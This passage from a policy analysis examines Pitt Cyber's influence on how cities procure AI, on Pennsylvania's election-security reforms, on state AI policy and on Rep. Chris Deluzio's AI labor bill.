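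Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves, so their purchases largely determined which AI they used. A formal purchase usually begins with a public request for proposals. Staff score the bids, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner. In some cities the council must then approve it. But cities often acquired AI without these steps. Employees could use free tools or buy ones priced below a set amount on a city card. Cities also "piggybacked" on contracts that other governments had negotiated, usually without renegotiating the terms. Palantir donated its predictive policing software to New Orleans.

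Oversight varied widely between cities. In one, the technology department often did not learn about cheap AI tools until after someone had bought them, while another sent even donated tools through a central review. The task force's advice to check contracts before the Pittsburgh City Council votes would miss tools that need no contract, because they never go before the council.

Johnson and colleagues concluded from 19 interviews that cities most often acquire AI outside formal procurement. That may well be true, but the interviews can't establish it because the researchers did not count purchases. They recruited participants through their own contacts and those people's contacts, and ten of the 19 worked in cities of more than 500,000 people. They interviewed no vendors or residents. The study is much better evidence that these ways around review exist, and of how they work, than of how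 much AI cities acquire through them.

It also found problems with purchases that did go through review. Vendors often cited intellectual property when they refused to describe their training data or give accuracy figures for different demographic groups. When vendors did answer, employees couldn't always interpret the results. A privacy specialist wondered how her department was supposed to know whether a reported statistic was good. Pittsburgh's policy of questioning suppliers about their algorithms could easily run into both problems.

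Having the authority to reject a purchase helped most. In one city that required products to pass an AI review before purchase, the technology director turned a product down because the vendor told her that basic performance information was "proprietary." In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

In the April comment, the team had told OMB that federal purchasing power could push the whole market toward more openness, and that cities could benefit from notices that vendors already had to send to federal agencies. After completing the interviews, Johnson and colleagues were less hopeful. They questioned whether buyers could make vendors behave responsibly and suggested looking at direct regulation as well. The two positions are compatible, since the federal government is a far more important customer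 than any city, but they suggest that contract clauses work best for buyers that vendors depend on.

The study contains a more direct claim of influence than anything in the OMB documents. After interviewing the people in charge of purchasing, researchers from Pitt Cyber and its partners sent them educational material that addressed their questions. The researchers report that these conversations often prompted cities to join peer networks or revise how they bought AI, and in some cases to adopt new AI policies. However, this evidence comes from the researchers themselves, and because they promised the cities anonymity, outsiders can't compare the policies before and after.

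Pitt Cyber would also share any credit, since only two of the seven authors, Silva and Schwanke, were from there. The lead author, Nari Johnson, was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, and a Carnegie Mellon fund supported the project. The team later turned the findings into *Procuring Public Sector AI*, a Pitt Cyber guide for city staff.

### Pitt Cyber among the accountability groups

In Washington, Pitt Cyber was a minor participant among many. The Leadership Conference's *The Center for Civil Rights and Technology Comments on OMB Procurement Guidance* (2024) came from a coalition of more than 250 national organizations. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) commented on the draft OMB memo, then published CDT's *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024), which compiled requests from several groups, including the ACLU and Data & Society. Its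 later report examined how existing policy applied to federal AI procurement (CDT, 2024). CDT also answered the same request for information as Pitt Cyber, proposing to add measures of responsible AI to a scorecard that already grades agencies on how they manage technology. It argued that the scorecard had pushed agencies toward cloud computing because their grades were so visible (CDT, 2024).

Another advantage the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had over Pitt Cyber in this debate was that other advocates cited its work. When the Brennan Center wrote about vendors' trade secrets, it relied partly on EPIC's comment on the draft memo and on an earlier EPIC report about companies that make decisions for governments. EPIC's comment built on years of similar submissions. No comparable use of Pitt Cyber's comments by another group or by OMB has come to light.

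Pitt Cyber's approach was closer to that of two research-minded nonprofits. Upturn (2023) investigates how particular technologies affect historically disadvantaged communities, and Data & Society's *Response to the Request for Comments on OMB's Advancing Governance, Innovation* (2023) drew on its research into the social effects of automation. The AI Now Institute, a research group, shared Pitt Cyber's interest in procurement. In *AI Now Submission to the Office and Management and Budget*, it called procurement a key way to hold government AI accountable. Pitt Cyber's contribution was unusual because it drew on the accounts of city employees who had dealt with the vendors and would often speak only to researchers they had some reason to trust.

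AI was only part of the institute's work. It also ran programs on elections and disinformation, and a summer cybersecurity camp for nearly 150 high school students. In 2023, it sent advice on AI to the US Commerce Department and a United Nations advisory body. That year it also hosted Alan Davidson, the Commerce official in charge of a new inquiry into AI accountability, for the inquiry's launch. The Pitt News' *Biden administration official talks AI accountability procedures at Pitt panel* reported his call for comments on audits and other ways to build trust in AI. The visit shows that Pitt Cyber had access to a senior official, though he was asking everyone for advice.

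Partnerships partly made up for Pitt Cyber's small size. Besides its work with Carnegie Mellon, Pitt Cyber agreed in 2024 to spend five years on AI safety research with the ADAPT Centre at Trinity College Dublin, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2024). That September, it held a workshop on data governance with the City of Pittsburgh and MetroLab, a network that connects universities with local governments.

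The Government AI Coalition probably had a more direct effect on how cities buy AI than Pitt Cyber did, because it gave them documents they could use immediately. These include a fact sheet on which vendors report how they trained and tested a system, and a contract addendum that requires vendors to fix AI failures and let the city monitor performance. Many of the employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed were using language from the addendum, and most of the cities planned to pick the parts they cared about instead of adopting the templates whole. Pitt Cyber and Carnegie Mellon had urged OMB to study the same documents. Their later research found that the templates don't work when a city buys a tool with a purchasing card, because the city usually accepts the vendor's terms as they are.

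## State policy, testimony and Chris Deluzio in Congress

Pitt Cyber began working on Pennsylvania's voting machines in 2018, two years before it began work on algorithms, when it formed the Blue Ribbon Commission on Pennsylvania's Election Security. Like the later task force, the commission had foundation money and prominent members, and its advice was nonbinding. Pennsylvania's counties had replaced their paperless machines by the 2020 presidential election, while most of the task force's advice has had no known result.

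### The election security commission

Hickton chaired the commission with Paul McNulty, president of Grove City College and a former US deputy attorney general. Members included the head of the state association of county commissioners, whose counties would have to buy any new machines, and a former state official who had overseen elections. Dick Thornburgh, a former Republican governor, was a senior adviser.

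In 2018 more than 80% of Pennsylvania's registered voters lived in precincts whose machines recorded votes only in electronic memory. Computer scientists had long known how to tamper with such machines. In 2007 Andrew Appel of Princeton bought a used one, and his graduate student J. Alex Halderman quickly altered its software so that someone could easily change the vote count in a way that was hard to detect. More than a decade later, 574 precincts in the state still used that model.

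*Study and Recommendations*, the commission's final report, published in January 2019, argued that the lack of paper records made every other weakness worse. Without them, officials could neither recount the votes after a suspected attack nor refute a foreign government that falsely claimed to have hacked the machines. The commission knew of no public evidence that anyone had compromised a recent election result.

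It made 11 recommendations. The most urgent was for counties to switch to paper ballots that voters mark by hand or with a device, and for the state to decertify the paperless machines by the end of 2019. It also called for the legislature to help pay for the switch, perhaps through a bond, and for a risk-limiting audit after every election. In these audits, officials count a sample of paper ballots by hand and compare it with the machine results. If the sample does not support the reported outcome, they can go on to a full recount.

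The state had already started on the main recommendation when the commission issued its first advice in September 2018. That April, the state's top election official, Robert Torres, had directed all counties to have systems with a paper record by the end of 2019, according to PhillyVoice. Governor Tom Wolf had begun pressing counties after federal authorities warned that Russian hackers had targeted Pennsylvania in 2016, according to an Associated Press story in The Columbian.

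Pressure also came from a lawsuit by Jill Stein, the Green Party's 2016 presidential candidate, over the voting machines and the barriers to a recount. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pennsylvania commits to new voting machines, election audit* (2018) reported that Wolf's administration settled in November 2018. It promised a paper record for every voter in 2020 and, by 2022, audits before officials certified results. A federal judge kept the power to enforce the deal. Pitt Cyber's commission, which had no such power, published its final report two months later.

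### The fight over money and decertification

The commission could still influence how quickly the state acted and who paid. In *Testimony Submitted to the Pennsylvania Senate State Government Committee* on 26 March 2019, Deluzio (2019) asked legislators to give the counties money, require risk-limiting audits by law, and add no new limits on the state's power to decertify machines. The county commissioners' association estimated that replacing the machines would cost about $125 million, but the state had only $14.2 million, mostly from the federal government.

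His third request concerned Senate Bill 48, which he said would delay the new machines beyond the 2020 elections. Some legislators thought the counties needed more time. Deluzio replied that Virginia had decertified its last paperless machines two months before an election in 2017, while Pennsylvania had given its counties more than a year and a half.

In July Wolf vetoed a bill that offered counties $90 million but would have required a legislative commission to review any future mass decertification of voting machines. He objected that the review would slow the state's response to flaws in its machines, according to WHYY's *Wolf vetoes voting machine funding bill, leaves counties in limbo*. Deluzio's argument was similar, but Wolf also opposed the bill because it would have ended straight-party voting, which lets people vote for all of a party's candidates at once.

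On 31 October, Wolf signed a compromise, Act 77. PAcast's *Governor Wolf Signs Historic Election Reform Bill Including New Mail-in Voting* (2019), from the state's media service, described a $90 million bond for new voting systems. MeriTalk reported that the bond would cover 60% of the counties' costs. But the act also restricted decertification (Pennsylvania General Assembly, 2019). Before withdrawing approval from a type of machine in half or more of the counties, the state must now send legislative leaders a written plan, with costs and a funding source, at least 180 days before the replacements take effect.

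Deluzio therefore got the money but lost part of the argument over decertification. The Stein settlement had already committed the state to audits of some kind. Even the money is weak evidence of the commission's influence, because the counties wanted it, Wolf had requested $75 million, and both parties said they supported funding. WHYY linked the purchases to the Stein settlement, and MeriTalk linked them to the April 2018 directive. The commission itself had praised the state for requiring paper records.

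The commission probably gave bipartisan support to a policy that others had started. That support may have helped Wolf keep to his deadline against a Republican legislature, though no official has said so. The commission had access to Wolf's administration. It thanked Kathy Boockvar, his adviser on elections, for her cooperation, and she soon took over the department that ran the replacement program. But that department refused to show the commission its contingency plans for a cyberattack, calling them too sensitive.

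Pittsburgh's police forecasts had also stopped before Pitt Cyber gave its advice. What followed was different because the election commission had one clear remedy to recommend and was pushing in the same direction as a governor, a federal court and nearly every expert in the field. The task force had no such allies when it asked agencies to disclose and review their algorithms, and the agencies faced no deadline to respond.

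### Testimony to legislatures

The election commission accounts for most of Pitt Cyber's known testimony to the state legislature. The table combines Pitt Cyber's list of commission documents with its 2024 annual report.

| Date | Body | Witness | Subject and request | AI or algorithms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Pennsylvania Senate State Government Committee | Hickton and McNulty, in writing | Election security; exact request not established | No |
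| October 2018 | Pennsylvania House State Government Committee | Hickton and McNulty, in writing | Election security; exact request not established | No |
| 26 March 2019 | Pennsylvania Senate State Government Committee | Deluzio | Money for machines, mandatory audits, no new limits on decertification | No |
| 2024 | Pennsylvania Senate; committee not established | Mai Abdelhakim, an engineering professor and affiliate scholar | Cybersecurity of local governments; exact request not established | No |

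There is no known testimony by Hickton, Schwanke, Deluzio or Jessica Kuntz to the state legislature on AI, or to Congress on any subject. Hickton was staff director of the House subcommittee on the coronavirus crisis from May 2020 to June 2021, according to the University of Pittsburgh, while he was chairing the task force. That role is not evidence that he advised members on algorithms.

State legislators did invite others from the university to speak about AI. A witness from its McGowan Institute for Regenerative Medicine appeared at a hearing of the Pennsylvania House Democratic Policy Committee (2024). When two Republican-led policy committees met in Pittsburgh in 2025, the university's medical school sent Hooman Rashidi, who runs its center for AI, according to CPACE's *Reshaping Pennsylvania's Economy*. The second hearing was about economic growth, so a specialist in government accountability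 was not an obvious witness.

### Pennsylvania's rules on AI

Governor Josh Shapiro signed an executive order on generative AI in September 2023. It set ten values for state agencies, including fairness, privacy and transparency. Within a week his administration had published a policy for employees, and it later added generative AI to their mandatory security training, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania.

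Shapiro's administration looked to other universities for advice. It named Carnegie Mellon's Block Center for Technology and Society as a partner when Shapiro signed the order, and it also worked with Penn State. In October 2025 the University of Pennsylvania agreed to advise the state on AI policy, strategy and implementation. Pitt Cyber's clearest contact with the governor's office on technology was a student competition, whose finalists presented Shapiro's staff with ideas for reducing online hate in 2024.

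The findings about vendors and hidden AI features may have reached state officials through the Block Center. The center houses the Responsible AI Initiative, Pitt Cyber's partner in the 2024 advice to OMB. But the state's partnership with the center began before that research, and no document or official confirms that the state received the findings.

The Joint State Government Commission, the legislature's research agency, released the most thorough state study in January 2026. A 20-member advisory committee that included two University of Pennsylvania professors, Richard Berk and Cary Coglianese, helped with the study, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn professors advise state-wide guidance on AI regulation* (2026). It is unclear whether anyone from Pitt Cyber took part.

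Several of the committee's recommendations resemble those in the task force's report. According to City & State's *5 takeaways from new state government report on AI* (2026), the committee called for disclosing the use of automated tools in "high-risk decisions" such as hiring, college admissions and insurance. Developers would have to assess how their systems might affect privacy, due process and equal protection. Workers would get reasonable notice of AI tools that could affect their jobs. The committee also wanted legislators to review any AI law three to five years after it took effect, a longer wait than the task force's evaluation after one year.

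These ideas had become common by 2026, so the overlap is weak evidence that the committee took them from Pittsburgh. The committee was also as concerned with private business as with government. It accepted that trade secrets make full disclosure difficult and asked developers for as much "non-proprietary information" as they could give. The task force had been stricter about systems that outsiders could not audit.

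State legislators have concentrated on how companies and campaigns use AI. The state House passed a bill by Representative Tarik Khan that would let political candidates sue people who knowingly spread deepfakes misrepresenting them. In April 2026 a House committee considered a bill requiring disclosure of AI-generated advertising and another to fund public education about AI, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats. Another bill, on health care, had a hearing in December 2025. None is mainly about Pitt Cyber's specialty, the algorithms that governments use on their own residents, and no evidence connects the institute to any of them.

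### Deluzio's path to Congress

Deluzio was Pitt Cyber's most direct link to lawmaking. He was a Navy veteran who had served in Iraq and practiced corporate law before working on elections at the Brennan Center. He joined the institute in 2018 as its legal and policy scholar to support the election commission. The commission thanked him for his "tremendous contribution" to its report. As policy director, he specialized in technology and civil rights, particularly voting rights, elections and government algorithms. He sat on the task force until it issued its report.

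In November 2022 Deluzio won Pennsylvania's 17th congressional district, northwest of Pittsburgh, with about 53% of the vote, and he took office the following January. Shortly after the election he told Jones, the editor of the University Times, that his work at Pitt Cyber was "going to be a real asset." He mentioned elections, cyber threats and government use of algorithms, and he expected to draw on the experts he had met at the university and elsewhere in the city. Hickton hoped the institute's work had "sharpened [Deluzio's] talents" in a way that would be relevant in Congress.

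Both men talked about knowledge and contacts, and neither promised a bill based on the task force's recommendations. In the same interview, Deluzio listed his priorities as manufacturing jobs, stronger protections for unions, veterans' care and affordable education.

### The bill on robot bosses

His best-known AI bill came from that labor agenda. In December 2025, he joined Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, and James Moylan, a Republican from Guam, in reviving the No Robot Bosses Act (Haswell, 2025, *Congressmembers Deluzio, Bonamici, Moylan Restart Push to Protect Workers from AI*). Bob Casey, then a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, had introduced the original bill in July 2023.

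Casey's bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems for decisions about workers and job applicants. Suppose a warehouse uses software that ranks employees by speed and recommends firing the slowest. The company would have had to test the software for discrimination before using it and every year afterward, and tell employees what the software did and what data it used. A manager would have had to find independent support for the recommendation before acting on it, and the employee could have disputed the result. A new division of the Labor Department would have overseen the rules.

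The task force had also wanted notice and outside testing, but for public agencies. Casey's bill went further on human review, because the task force had set out no way to contest a result. But the bill covered only employment decisions, not public services such as child welfare.

It is unclear whether the revived bill has advanced since December 2025. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a member would have to reintroduce it.

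Deluzio's view of federal attempts to override state AI laws is harder to establish. In May 2025 he and other House Democrats voted against a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their own AI rules for ten years. But they also opposed the bill's tax and Medicaid cuts, so his vote is weak evidence of his view on the AI provision, which the Senate later removed. In Harrisburg, the Pennsylvania House committee that met in April 2026 also took up a resolution urging Congress and the White House to stop trying to block state regulation of AI.

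### Institute ideas or labor politics?

Pitt Cyber may have had influence in Congress through Deluzio. Few members had spent two years on a task force about government algorithms, and he would have known from that work why a human who approves a computer's recommendation may not be much of a safeguard. He then backed a bill with protections similar to those he had endorsed in Pittsburgh.

The bill's origins count against this. Casey introduced it first, and he didn't need the task force to think of it, because notice, testing and human review were already standard proposals for regulating automated decisions. Deluzio also had his own reasons to care about managers' power. Medill News Service describes him as a former union organizer, and he helped University of Pittsburgh faculty unionize with the United Steelworkers.

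Deluzio's other bills suggest a similar focus on protecting consumers and families. In 2026 his office announced a bill to ban private equity firms from youth sports, which he accused them of making unaffordable. He introduced another with Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, that would have the surgeon general recommend limits on children's screen time but would create no new rules for technology companies.

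Labor and consumer politics explain Chris Deluzio's choice of bills better than his years at Pitt Cyber. The institute more plausibly helped him understand the technology and judge the details, as he and Hickton had predicted. A bill requiring public agencies to disclose their algorithms or submit them to outside review would be much stronger evidence that he was pursuing the task force's program in Congress.
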